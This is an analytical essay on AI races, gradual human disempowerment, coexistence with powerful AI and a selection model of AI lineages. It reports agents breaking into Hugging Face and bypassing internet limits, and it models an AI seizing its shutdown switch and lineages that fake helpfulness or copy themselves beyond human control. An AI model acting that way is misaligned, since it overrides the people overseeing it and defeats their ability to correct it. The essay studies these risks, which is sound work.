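The clearest sign of a race among AI companies in 2026 came in February, when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy it would not pause without a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This is close to what the 2013 model predicts when capabilities are public, which is that the leader takes only as many safety precautions as its lead allows.

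OpenAI's behaviour over the summer counts against the simplest race models, in which no developer slows down alone. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, it paused part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its own *Path to Astra* (2026). In September it paused training of its most capable models after an agent in training got around limits on its internet access, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It also shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026).

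These decisions show restraint but not coordination. Each followed an incident or a worrying test, and a company that has just had an accident can have selfish reasons to slow down. Between the two pauses, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first of these steps without waiting for other companies. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised to match that commitment, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

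This resembles the conditional promise in the two-developer game, because evaluators inside the companies could tell each one whether the other is really taking precautions. But the matching promises covered only the evaluators, not the pace of development. Ten days after the essay, Anthropic released another model, Claude Opus 5.5. Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, although his company, Meta, had delayed a model over safety concerns.

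On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) calls it voluntary and legally unenforceable. The accord shows that direct rivals can agree on a text. In the game's terms, it adds some verification but no fine, so it will change behaviour only if companies, customers or governments react to what the auditors find. A few days earlier the United States had announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a dialogue on advanced AI, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). None of these measures limits how fast anyone builds AI.

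### Failure without an attack

A slower race would give people more time to make AI systems safe. But humans could also lose influence because AI systems work well and people keep delegating to them. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described a catastrophe of this kind that begins with the difference between what people want and what they can measure.

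Trial and error works well for goals whose results can be measured easily and soon. A campaign can test many messages and keep the ones that win votes for its candidate, but this method can't help voters work out whether electing that candidate would lead to the society they want. Police can lower the number of reported crimes by preventing crime or by discouraging people from reporting it. AI makes the search for ways to improve any such number much more powerful, so the number becomes a worse measure of the real goal.

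Christiano expects people to notice this at first and choose better measures. Eventually the system becomes too complicated for anyone to repair without AI, and the AI that repairs it again pursues something measurable. Investors still own profitable companies, but their advisers manipulate them into believing that their money is having the effects they wanted. People may never all agree that things have gone wrong, because they really do get richer for a while.

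In the second half of his story, some AI systems do seek influence, and they behave well because good behaviour earns it. If people are good at stopping small failures, they may never get a medium-sized one as a warning. Then, when society can no longer run without these systems, a war or a cyberattack makes many of them fail at once. Unlike the first half, this half depends on AI that in some sense seeks power.

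*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, imagines an economy that nobody controls. Companies adopt software that manages their staff, then replace the managers and later the engineers. The most automated companies trade mainly with one another. They sell people cheap goods and give their former workers generous retirement packages, which makes harm hard to prove under competition laws that focus on consumers. Countries with loose rules boom, and stricter ones relax their rules or fall behind. By the time people are sure the companies do not serve them, they depend on the companies too much to stop them. Eventually, farmland, drinking water or oxygen runs out.

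Critch tells three versions of this story, all with the same ending. In the first, companies automate management first and bypass the banks. In another, they automate engineering first. In a third, the banks automate themselves to keep up. He compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. If someone distracts one walker, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Aligning or shutting down one company's AI would therefore not be enough, so he wants to reduce the competitive pressure itself.

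Critch's story includes little about the role of the owners. A company whose AI faithfully served its shareholders could be just as automated and efficient, so competition alone doesn't explain why the company would end up killing them. Part of Critch's explanation is that the companies' real objectives lie in networks that nobody fully understands, which is again the problem of misaligned goals. Shared harms could be another part, since each company might gain from pollution that hurts everyone. Governments have solved some problems of this kind, for example by phasing out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

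### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, give the most detailed account of how humans could lose influence step by step. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do for two reasons. People steer these systems on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and the systems need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. The second reason is easy to overlook because it has always been there. If AI takes over the work, the systems no longer need people, and people also have less power to steer them, because a strike has no force when the employer doesn't need the strikers.

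Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and about 60% of national income goes to labour, so human wants and work drive most economic activity. Competition pushes companies to replace workers with AI that costs less, works around the clock and can be copied. People also stop learning skills that they expect AI to take over, which speeds up their replacement. Wages might rise for a while and then collapse before automation is complete.

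People could become less influential while getting richer. Suppose humans direct 99% of an economy and AI systems direct 1%. The human part grows by 2% a year and the AI part by 10%. After 61 years, each directs half, though the human part has more than tripled. After a century, humans direct about 5%. In a worse version, humans also have to compete with AI systems for land and energy, and some can no longer afford what they need to live.

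**Culture.** Ideas and customs have always needed people to carry them, so any that destroyed their carriers tended to die out too. That limit would disappear if AI systems wrote, spread and read most of what circulated. Kulveit and colleagues give an early example, the Microsoft chatbot that called itself Sydney and threatened a journalist in 2023. People posted their conversations with it online, and those posts became training data. Models from other companies, including Meta's Llama 3.1, now adopt the same persona after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small and people did most of the spreading, but the persona lasted partly because machines can easily reproduce it.

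Governments built schools and extended political rights partly because they needed skilled workers, willing soldiers and taxes. Even a dictator has to worry that police officers will refuse an order. A government that lived off taxes on AI companies and relied on AI for its security would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Elections could continue while AI systems drafted laws, advised politicians on how to vote on them and interpreted the laws that passed.

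Countries that live on oil money are the nearest existing comparison. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues that such states neglect their people because they do not need them, and calls for governments to tax AI before they lose the incentive to share the proceeds. The comparison is imperfect, since Saudi Arabia and Oman give their citizens little political power but spend heavily on public services, and Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and still is. Norway's example supports acting early, while voters still have influence.

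When an economy, culture or state fails people, the other two may also fail to protect them. For example, if a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income, this replaces lost wages, but citizens then depend on a state that no longer needs their taxes.

### Whether people could still choose

Owners and voters would keep their legal rights throughout this process, which is the main reason to doubt that it would be completed. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, points out that people could vote to keep AI out of critical sectors. They could also allow AI-run companies to grow only after those companies had built a record of good conduct, or require developers to vary their training methods so that AI systems do not all share the same goals.

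Kulveit and colleagues reply that companies profiting from AI will spend some of the profits on changing laws and opinions, as the tobacco industry did for decades. Many governments did eventually restrict smoking, which supports the other side, but they took a long time, and AI companies may not give them as much. Christiano told the podcast AXRP (2021) that once people had delegated their work to something like 100 billion AI workers, they would eventually be unable to undo it, because they would have no other way to get the work done and the AI workers could stop them. If he is right, votes will have much more effect early in the process than late.

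AI could also make people more influential. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) suggests that an AI system that knew its user's views could speak for them in consultations and lawmaking that most people don't have time for. This would help with the complexity that Kulveit and colleagues fear. It would not by itself remove the competitive pressure, because two developers with perfectly obedient AI advisers would still both rush if their payoffs stayed the same. Advisers could change those payoffs by helping the developers negotiate an agreement and check on each other.

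*The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that people could lose real authority even to a single AI that sincerely wanted the best for them. Such an AI would see their power to overrule it as a drawback, so its best option might be to leave them in charge in name only. This shows that competition is not the only route to disempowerment. But the argument seems much weaker for an AI that counts self-government as part of people's welfare, since it would see the loss of real authority as a harm.

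*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) raises a different objection, that gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress. A financial crash, a war or a political backlash could interrupt it. This is a fair criticism of any forecast that treats the outcome as inevitable. But an interruption would help in the long run only if people used it to recover abilities and powers they had given up.

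People can hand work to AI without losing control of it. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people can delegate a great deal and still keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the AI and institutions that can change the arrangement. For example, a tax office that lets AI assess every return still has control if it could bring back human assessors within a year. But if nobody remembers how to do the job and the AI's owners can block any change in the law, voters have lost control of the office, even if a human minister still signs the annual report.

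## Whether powerful AI and humans would settle into coexistence

Humans could lose control of AI systems without ending up at war with them, because two parties with conflicting goals can settle into an equilibrium in which neither destroys the other. In *What would power-seeking, misaligned AGI actually do?*, an essay entered in a contest on AI risk, Kiel Brennan-Marquez argues that this is by far the most likely outcome. He accepts that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do, might be misaligned and more powerful than we are, but he doubts that attacking us would serve its goals better than the alternatives.

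### Bees, jellyfish and plankton

Brennan-Marquez finds three kinds of peaceful outcome in nature. One is mutualism, in which both sides gain. Humans could do terrible damage to bees but have good reason to protect them, because bees pollinate crops. He imagines bee intellectuals in 10,000 BC who warn that *Homo sapiens* may destroy them. Their worry would be reasonable, but they would overrate the danger if they overlooked what bees offer humans. Predators can also benefit from leaving prey alone. Ethiopian wolves walk among gelada monkeys without eating the young ones, apparently because the monkeys' presence helps them catch rodents.

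Another outcome is avoidance. A swimmer who meets a jellyfish swims away, and rival gangs often look for new territory because a war would do both too much damage. The most common outcome is indifference, which is how people treat nearly all plankton.

He expects greater capability to make all of these easier, and attacks easier too. An AI that could easily kill people could also easily stay out of their way, or find new uses for them. If it wanted rare orchids, for example, it might hire people to search for them. He therefore sees no reason why the share of catastrophic outcomes should be higher for AI than in nature.

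Some of his peaceful outcomes are not obviously good. He allows that an AI might domesticate us, and suggests that domestication has not been a catastrophe for Bengal cats. But a cat's owner decides where it lives and whether it breeds, and people in that position would be disempowered even if they were comfortable.

### Which relationships to count

The argument depends on a base rate, meaning how often an outcome occurs in comparable cases, and that rate depends heavily on which cases are considered comparable. Suppose, with invented figures, that people settle an island with 1,000 other species and ten of them, or 1%, die out. If all ten were among 20 species of large animals that lived on land people wanted, the extinction rate for that group was 50%. Humans would probably resemble the large animals more than the other 980 species, since we occupy land, use a lot of energy and can interfere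 with an AI's plans.

A survey of existing relationships also leaves out extinct species. Sailors began to visit Mauritius regularly around 1600. They had no hostility toward the dodo, but it was extinct by the end of the century, largely because of the rats, pigs and other animals that came with the ships. Brennan-Marquez acknowledges that human indifference has been disastrous for many rainforest species, but he counts such cases as a small part of the total.

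Some species may also coexist only because the stronger can't eliminate the weaker. People have never had a practical way to get rid of jellyfish, so the survival of jellyfish is poor evidence of human restraint. Smallpox is a more worrying comparison. For centuries people mostly lived with it or kept away from the sick, but they eradicated it once they had a vaccine that could be transported without spoiling and were able to organise a worldwide campaign. Examples from nature show that a stronger party doesn't always destroy a weaker one, but they aren't enough to estimate how likely humans and AI are to coexist.

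### Indifference when both sides need the same things

Human indifference to plankton is harmless only as long as human activity leaves the sea habitable. AI that is indifferent to people could likewise harm them, because if instrumental convergence holds, AI systems with very different goals would all have uses for the land and energy that keep people alive.

Some people expect a superintelligent AI to leave us alone because space has far more energy than Earth. Yudkowsky disagrees in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, an essay published by MIRI, the research institute he co-founded. If an AI surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, leaving a gap for Earth's sunlight would reduce the energy it collected by about 4.5 parts in ten billion. He compares this to asking Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion. Arnault doesn't give $77 to everyone who would like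 it, and an AI that didn't care whether Earth had sunlight would have no reason to accept even this small loss.

However, most rich people would give up $77 to save a stranger who was drowning in front of them. Even a very slight concern for humans would be enough for an AI to make such a small sacrifice, so the disagreement is about whether training would leave it with any concern for them.

Sparing humans would take such a tiny share of an AI's resources only if the AI had already spread across the solar system. Eight billion people living at Bangladesh's population density, about 1,300 per square kilometre, would fill roughly 4% of Earth's land. That is about 90 million times the share of sunlight in Yudkowsky's example, and farming alone now takes up about a third of all land. An AI still confined to Earth would therefore give up much more by sparing us, at the stage when extra resources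 would speed its growth most. But it would probably also still need human help at that stage.

### When attack becomes cheaper than avoidance

Greater capability can lead an AI to switch from avoiding humans to eliminating them, even if it also makes avoidance easier. In an invented example, eliminating humans takes an AI 100 units of resources, while avoiding them takes 10 and means leaving them resources that it values at 5. Avoidance is the better choice for the AI, at 15 units against 100. Later the AI becomes a hundred times more capable, so elimination takes 1 unit and avoidance 0.1. It still values the resources left to humans at 5, so elimination is now the better choice, at 1 unit against 5.1.

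| | At first | A hundred times more capable |
|---|---|---|
| Eliminate humans | 100 | 1 |
| Avoid them and leave them their resources | 10 + 5 = 15 | 0.1 + 5 = 5.1 |

At first the AI does better by avoiding humans than by eliminating them, but this reverses as it becomes more capable. The reversal assumes that the resources left to humans stay worth 5 to the AI while its other losses, 100 from elimination and 10 from avoidance, shrink. If capability divides both of those losses by *k*, elimination becomes the better option when 100/*k* is less than 10/*k* + 5, which happens once *k* exceeds 18. If the AI instead found so much land and energy elsewhere that it valued our share at only 0.05, its total loss from avoidance would be 0.15 at *k* = 100, and the peace would last. Brennan-Marquez is right that capability makes both options easier, but his argument leaves out what the AI continues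 to give up by letting people keep their resources.

With the numbers in the right-hand column, peace returns if the cost of elimination rises by more than 4.1. Retaliation could raise it that much. If humans had an even chance of destroying 10 units of the AI's property before they lost, elimination would cost 6 instead of 1. But the AI would probably get better at preventing retaliation too, so this protection would weaken over time.

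Uncertainty about whether an attack would succeed can also protect people. Suppose the AI values its future at 1,000 and would lose all of it if an attack failed. A chance of failure just over 0.4% would then deter it. However, leaving humans alone is also risky, because they might switch the AI off or build a rival. A 1% chance of that would add 10 to the AI's expected loss from leaving them alone. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) includes a possible shutdown in its model of when a self-interested AI would seize power. If the risk of shutdown were 1% a month, an AI would have only about a 30% chance of running for ten years. It could remove this risk by taking control of the switch, without killing anyone, so the risk of shutdown is a better reason to expect disempowerment than extinction.

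If the AI valued our survival at more than 4.1, it would spare us, and this protection would not weaken as the AI grew stronger, provided that its values stayed the same.

Humans could also offer to live on less. The more capable AI would lose 1 by attacking and 0.1 through avoidance, so it would be better off with peace only if the resources left to people were worth less than 0.9. Humans would therefore have to give up more than four-fifths of what they had. Both sides might prefer that to a war, but it would still be terrible for most people.

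### Trading with ants

Humans would do better if an AI wanted something they could provide. A common reply is that we don't trade with ants, because ants have nothing we need and we could take it if they did. Katja Grace thinks we don't trade with ants because we can't tell them what we want or make a deal they would remember. If we could, they might clean the insides of pipes, look for leaks in walls, or leave our kitchens in return for a plate of honey. She estimates that a colony of a million ants could live on about $3 worth of sugar a day and clean the floor of a small cafeteria for about $5, much less than a human cleaner charges. We couldn't force ants to do this work, since all we can do to them is kill them and take their crumbs.

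An AI could talk to us, so the communication barrier that prevents us from trading with ants would not exist. But communication also makes coercion possible. People cannot threaten ants into cleaning a floor, but they have forced other people to work for most of recorded history. Grace also concedes that AI systems will probably eventually do everything humans can. We might then be less useful to them than ants could be to us.

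### Comparative advantage and a living wage

People might still have work to sell even if AI systems were better at everything. A party has a comparative advantage in a task if it gives up less by doing the task than someone else would. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, give the example of a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could file her own taxes in half an hour. She hires an accountant who takes an hour and charges $300, because doing the job herself would cost her $500 in lost earnings.

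The economist Noah Smith, in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), applies this reasoning to AI. Unlike the lawyer, an AI can copy itself to get more working hours, but it may run short of chips. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI whose only goal is to find prime numbers. It could maintain its own computers better than people can, but controlling repair robots would take chip time away from finding primes. It might therefore trade with people for the repairs, perhaps offering the formula for a new vaccine.

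This works only while the AI is short of something that people don't need, such as specialised chips. If it were short of energy, which people can't live without, Salib and Goldstein accept that it would do best to seize the power supply and let people starve.

Gains from trade also don't guarantee a wage that people can live on. Suppose a robot can do a day of human work for $2, and a day's food costs $3. An employer who hires a person for $1 instead saves $1, and the worker is $1 richer. Both gain, but the worker still can't afford a day's food. *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that people still keep horses for entertainment, but far fewer than before the car.

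Automation has so far been better for workers than for horses, since average wages have risen over the past two centuries. Matthew Barnett's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025) explains why AI could change this if it could replace people in every task. Earlier machines took over only some tasks and people still did the rest, so human work remained scarce. Companies could add AI workers much faster than the human population grows, and few employers would pay a person more than an AI worker cost.

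Shares in AI companies or payments from the state could replace lost wages, but only while others respected people's claim to them. Yudkowsky similarly notes that European settlers could have traded peacefully with Native Americans but often took their land instead, because the land was worth more to them than the trade. Comparative advantage explains how two parties gain by dividing up work when each keeps what it owns, but it doesn't explain why the stronger party would let the weaker one keep its property.

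### Legal rights as a route to peace

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, propose to supply that reason by giving AI systems some of the rights that companies have. The systems could make contracts, own property and sue anyone who harmed them. The proposal is meant to protect humans, so it doesn't depend on whether the systems are conscious.

Under current law, an AI is its owner's property. A company whose AI shares 40% of its goals will want to replace it with one that shares 80%, and the police would support the company. The AI therefore has a reason to attack first, and humans have a reason to attack before it does. Salib and Goldstein model this conflict with invented payoffs, defining an attack as an attempt to permanently disable the other side.

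| | AI attacks | AI does not attack |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| Humans do not attack | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

The incentives are the same as in the game between two developers, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each. Promising never to switch an AI off would not reliably help, because humans would lose something by keeping the promise and the AI would expect them to break it. A peace treaty would be no better, since a successful attack might leave no court to enforce it.

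Courts could enforce small bargains, such as computing time in exchange for a vaccine. If each trade gives both sides 3, then after 1,667 trades each has earned more than the 5,000 it could have gained from a surprise attack. Salib and Goldstein value later gains as highly as earlier ones, and say that discounting them would generally just mean more trades are needed. But sometimes no number of trades would be enough. If each trade is worth 1% less than the one before, the total always stays below 300. For trade to beat a surprise attack, the decline must be less than 0.06% per trade. That is plausible if humans and AI systems trade thousands of times a day and expect to continue, but much less plausible for an AI that expects to manage without people soon.

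Even if both sides would do better by trading, mutual attack remains an equilibrium, because each side does worse by trading than by attacking if the other attacks. If lasting trade is worth 6,000 to each side, each should choose it only if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to do the same. If trade is worth 10,000, that threshold falls to about 17%. Salib and Goldstein think legal rights for AIs would help here too, by publicly signalling that humans intend to trade.

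Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence that trade makes people more peaceful. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other have less religious conflict. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian stocks to trade became more likely to vote for peace. But this evidence is all about humans, and none of these groups could expect to make the others' work worthless. Even between humans, trade doesn't always prevent war. Britain and Germany traded heavily before 1914, and Salib and Goldstein mention the First World War as arguably a preventive war, in which one power attacks before a rival outgrows it. Humans could have the same motive to attack AI systems while they still can.

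An AI with property could also buy weapons or political influence. Salib and Goldstein would therefore make its rights conditional on not increasing its ability to harm people, and would not give it the right to copy itself, improve itself or keep its activities private. They add that an AI with property has something to lose, so courts could deter it with fines. This answers one of the doubts about Cowen's idea of controlling AI through contracts, but only if courts can still enforce their rulings against the AI.

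Rights would also do little to improve the terms of a peace. In another example, a war would destroy a fifth of all resources and each side would have an even chance of winning the rest. Each could expect 40% from fighting, so both would prefer an equal split. If the AI had a 95% chance of winning, it could expect 76%, so humans could get at most 24% in a bargain. If the odds were the same but the war destroyed only 1% of resources, humans could get at most about 6%.

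Salib and Goldstein concede that an AI would have no reason to cooperate if it needed nothing from humans and could win with almost no losses. They believe such an AI would have to be extraordinarily powerful, since it would need to win before people could destroy the resources it wanted. They may overestimate how powerful an AI would have to be before it stopped cooperating. In the invented example of elimination and avoidance, the AI's choice reversed after it became only 18 times more capable. It still stood to lose more than 5 by attacking, but that was less than it would lose by letting people keep their share.

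## Mathematical models of humans and AI evolving together

Samuel Butler thought machines would treat people kindly for as long as they depended on them. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (November 2026), Andrew Lo, a financial economist at MIT, and his colleague Chaoyi Zhao used mathematics to examine whether natural selection favours AI systems that help humans if AI systems depend on humans. In their model, it does so only if people single out the helpful systems for support, and even then humans may get too little help to survive. Cowen had asked for this kind of formal model in his reply to Hendrycks.

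### Helping humans as insurance

Lo and Zhao's model contains a human population and an AI population. They count AI in instances, where one instance is the fixed amount of computing power needed to run one copy of a standard AI model. All instances of a lineage inherit the same policy. One AI generation is a cycle of training and release lasting three months to a year, so roughly 25 to 120 AI generations fit into one human generation.

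In each generation, an instance either spends everything it earns on making more instances, which is self-directed behaviour, or provides a service to humans, such as public-health work, and gives up part of its earnings. Lo and Zhao call the second behaviour aligned, so in their model "aligned" describes a system's behaviour, not its goals. A lineage's aligned share is the fraction of its instances whose behaviour is aligned.

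Instances of one lineage run on the same weights and often in the same data centres, so a single fault can stop them all at once. People can then restore some of them, but the instances they don't restore leave no successors unless the lineage has some ability to repair itself.

Helping humans reduces a lineage's fitness in every normal generation and doesn't automatically give it an advantage over its rivals. If helpful systems make humanity richer, and humanity then restores more AI systems of every kind, selfish lineages benefit as much as helpful ones. Lo and Zhao prove that if people restore systems indiscriminately, selection favours systems with no alignment at all. Butler's argument therefore fails in its original form, because dependence on humans is not enough to make selection favour alignment. Likewise, selection will not preserve the mutual benefit that Brennan-Marquez sees between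 humans and bees unless the lineages that provide it gain more than those that don't.

Alignment can be an advantage if people mostly restore the instances that helped them, because it then works as insurance against heavy losses. This insurance matters because growth multiplies from one generation to the next. A lineage that grows by 50% and then shrinks by 50% has an average growth of zero, but it has lost a quarter of its members. Its long-run size depends on the average logarithm of its growth, which gives heavy losses much more weight than a simple average does.

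In an invented example, a self-directed instance leaves 1.5 successors in a normal generation and an aligned one leaves 1.35. A shared failure strikes in one generation out of 20. People then restore only the aligned instances, each of which leaves one successor. A fully self-directed lineage has the most successors on average, about 1.43 per instance, but the first failure wipes it out. A fully aligned lineage survives every failure and averages 1.33. A half-aligned lineage loses half its members in each failure but grows faster than the fully aligned one the rest of the time. After 100 generations with five failures, it is about five times as large as the fully aligned one, even if none of its instances foresees a failure or wants insurance against one.

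### How much help selection favours

If people only restore systems after failures and give no rewards at other times, selection favours

aligned share = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)/*r* − (1 − *p*)(*hA*/*hH*)/*r*,

or 0 if this is negative and 1 if it is more than 1. The symbols have the following meanings:

- *p* is the chance that a shared failure strikes in a given AI generation.
- *c* is the fraction of its normal earnings that an aligned instance gives up.
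- *s* is people's targeting accuracy. They restore an aligned instance with probability *s* and a self-directed one with probability 1 − *s*.
- *r* = 2*s* − 1 is the difference between those two probabilities.
- *hA* is the number of successors an instance leaves after a failure through its lineage's own repairs.
- *hH* is the number of additional successors it leaves if humans restore it.

The term *p*/*c* reflects the value of aligned instances as insurance. With perfect targeting and no self-repair, a lineage with aligned share *f* has an average log growth of *p* log(*f* × *hH*) + (1 − *p*) log(*m*(1 − *cf*)), where *m* is the number of successors a self-directed instance leaves in a normal generation. Increasing *f* raises the first term at the rate *p*/*f* and lowers the second at the rate (1 − *p*)*c*/(1 − *cf*). Growth is highest when these rates are equal, at *f* = *p*/*c*. The rest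 of the formula lowers the optimal aligned share because people restore some systems that did nothing to earn it and the lineage can do some of the repairs itself.

The table shows the aligned share when *p* is 0.05 and *c* is 0.10.

| Targeting accuracy | No self-repair | *hA*/*hH* = 0.2 | *hA*/*hH* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| 95% | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| 90% | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0 |
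| 80% | 0.18 | 0 | 0 |

At 95% accuracy, alignment disappears once a lineage's capacity to repair itself exceeds about 42% of the human capacity. Below about 74% accuracy, it disappears even if the lineage cannot repair itself. Mistakes matter so much because they let self-directed instances benefit from being restored by people without giving up anything in return.

People could also reward aligned systems in normal times, for example with data or chips. If *B* is the reward as a fraction of normal earnings, selection favours full alignment whenever *r* × *B* is at least *c*. Lo and Zhao compare this to Hamilton's rule, with targeting in place of kinship. At 95% accuracy and a cost of 10%, a reward of about 11% is enough, however rare failures are. Rewards look much more dependable than insurance, although the model leaves out what people would give up to provide them.

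The formula assumes that instances of a lineage act independently. If they all acted identically in each generation, a lineage could not insure only half of its instances. In the example with 95% accuracy, selection would then favour full alignment if self-repair were below about 9% of human capacity, and no alignment if it were higher. Hundreds of the agents that attacked Hugging Face coordinated with one another, so this all-or-nothing version may better describe some future systems.

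### How much help humans need

Lo and Zhao describe human growth with a simple formula:

human growth rate = *g* + *E* × [*f* × *b*₊ − (1 − *f*) × *b*₋]

Here *g* is how fast humanity would grow without AI, *b*₊ is the benefit from aligned activity and *b*₋ is the harm from self-directed activity. *E* measures how strongly AI affects people, and it rises as AI becomes more abundant relative to humans. If *E* can never exceed some limit *L*, humans keep growing as long as the aligned share *f* is above

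(*b*₋ − *g*/*L*) / (*b*₊ + *b*₋).

If aligned activity does twice as much good as self-directed activity does harm, and *E* has no limit, humans survive only if the aligned share is above 1/3. A lineage with 95% targeting accuracy and *hA*/*hH* = 0.2 has an aligned share of 0.24. Selection preserves this share indefinitely, but humans still die out because, with *b*₋ set to 1, each unit of exposure to AI brings them a benefit of 0.24 × 2 = 0.48 and a harm of 0.76. To keep the aligned share above 1/3, self-repair would have to stay under about 11% of human capacity, well below the 42% at which alignment disappears.

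This outcome also requires that AI can outgrow humans without their help. The condition is *M* × [*p* log *hA* + (1 − *p*) log *m*] > *g*, where *M* is the number of AI generations per human generation. With *hA* = 0.2, *m* = 1.5 and *M* = 50, the AI population could grow about four-million-fold in one human generation, so the condition easily holds. The condition fails when *hA* is zero, because the first failure that humans did not repair would end the lineage.

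The model allows growth by a factor of four million because neither population ever runs out of land, energy or chips. It therefore cannot represent a direct conflict over these resources. The required aligned share is also sensitive to the limit of *E*. If *E* had a limit at which *g*/*L* was half of *b*₋, humans would need an aligned share of only 1/6, and 0.24 would be more than enough. Nobody has measured any of these quantities.

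In the model, humans have some protection if AI cannot repair itself. As the human population shrinks, people restore fewer systems, so each failure cuts the AI population more deeply and the harm to people falls. In one simulated run, the AI population collapsed, humans recovered, and then the AI population grew again. Lo and Zhao prove that under these conditions the human population cannot permanently decline towards zero. This result comes closest to confirming Butler's conjecture, but it sets no minimum population. The human population could become very small before it recovered, and a real population of that size might die out by chance.

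### How AI systems stop needing human repairs

A growing AI population can lose its reason to help humans even if its technology stays the same. Suppose people have a fixed total capacity for restoring systems after a failure. When the AI population doubles, each instance gets half as much of that capacity, so *hA*/*hH* doubles. At 95% accuracy, a ratio of 0.05 gives an aligned share of 0.39. Three doublings reduce the share to 0.34, then 0.24, then 0.03, and a fourth eliminates it. The aligned share never recovers if the AI population can keep growing without human help.

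Whether this dilution happens depends on how systems are repaired. Technicians and spare chips can serve only so many systems, but a software patch can fix a million copies as easily as one. Lo and Zhao assume that repairs are scarce when they study dilution, and that repairs are freely shared when they study how the two populations affect each other. Real failures would probably need some of both kinds of repair.

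A lineage may also invest in repairing itself. With 95% accuracy and *hH* = 1, an instance that spends a tenth of its earnings on helping humans gains 0.9 extra successors in a failure, or nine per unit of earnings spent. Selection favours spending nothing on self-repair until it brings more than nine successors per unit, and then favours spending nothing on humans. Self-repair technology could therefore improve for a long time without affecting alignment, and then a small further improvement could remove the whole incentive to help people.

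On the human side, the danger is free riding, because working out which AI systems are really helpful takes effort but benefits everyone. In Lo and Zhao's model, some people check a system before they restore it, others restore systems at random, and children inherit these habits. If the benefits reach everyone equally, people who skip the effort leave slightly more descendants, and checking dies out. With the same *p* and *c*, perfect checkers and no self-repair, selection stops favouring any alignment once fewer than about 49% of people check. If checkers keep part of the benefit for themselves, checking can last, but only if enough people do it early on.

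This is the least convincing part of the model as a forecast. People don't inherit a habit of evaluating software, and selection among humans would take many generations. Governments also pay inspectors out of taxes, so nobody can avoid contributing. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that human responses depend on more complex institutions than those in their model. However, the incentive to free ride exists without evolution. A company that pays for careful evaluation of AI systems bears the whole cost, while its competitors get some of the benefit.

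### Runs that luck decides

The size of the human population can also affect the level of alignment that selection favours. If more people can carry out more repairs, human population growth makes alignment more valuable to AI lineages, and the extra alignment helps the population grow. The same feedback can also drive decline, because a smaller population makes alignment less valuable and the loss of alignment shrinks the population further.

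Lo and Zhao simulated 1,000 runs of this process with the same starting populations but different random failures. The aligned share began below 0.32, the level humans needed. In 52% of runs it rose above that level within ten human generations, after which the human population in the model grows without limit.

Early failures helped humans. In one run that humans won, five failures occurred during the first human generation. They held the AI population back while the human population grew, and alignment reached the required level in the fourth generation. In a run that humans lost, only one failure occurred in the first generation. AI became abundant before it was helpful enough, so the human population fell, which reduced its capacity for repairs, and alignment dropped to zero. The 52% figure is meaningful only for these invented parameters, but the runs show that the same technology and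 policies could lead to opposite outcomes.

### Why harsh penalties can backfire

People can currently control AI systems more directly than through repairs, because they decide which systems to release and fund. Lo and Zhao model this control as a penalty, which is the fraction of its successors that a system loses if evaluators judge it to be self-directed. In their example, evaluators misjudge 10% of systems. A self-directed lineage risks the penalty, and a compliant one spends 10% of its earnings on helping people. A third lineage spends 15% on only appearing helpful, and a fourth spends 20% on copying itself through channels that people do not control. The last two always avoid the penalty.

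The table shows how fast each lineage grows, as a fraction of *m*. The fastest-growing one eventually dominates.

| Penalty | Self-directed | Compliant | Looks helpful | Escapes control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 30% | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 | 0.800 |

Real compliance works better than pretending when the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. A weaker penalty does not offset what a system gives up by helping. A harsher one does too much harm to honest systems that evaluators wrongly accuse. At 90%, a compliant lineage loses an average of 9% of its successors to false accusations, in addition to what it gives up by helping, so pretending becomes the better strategy.

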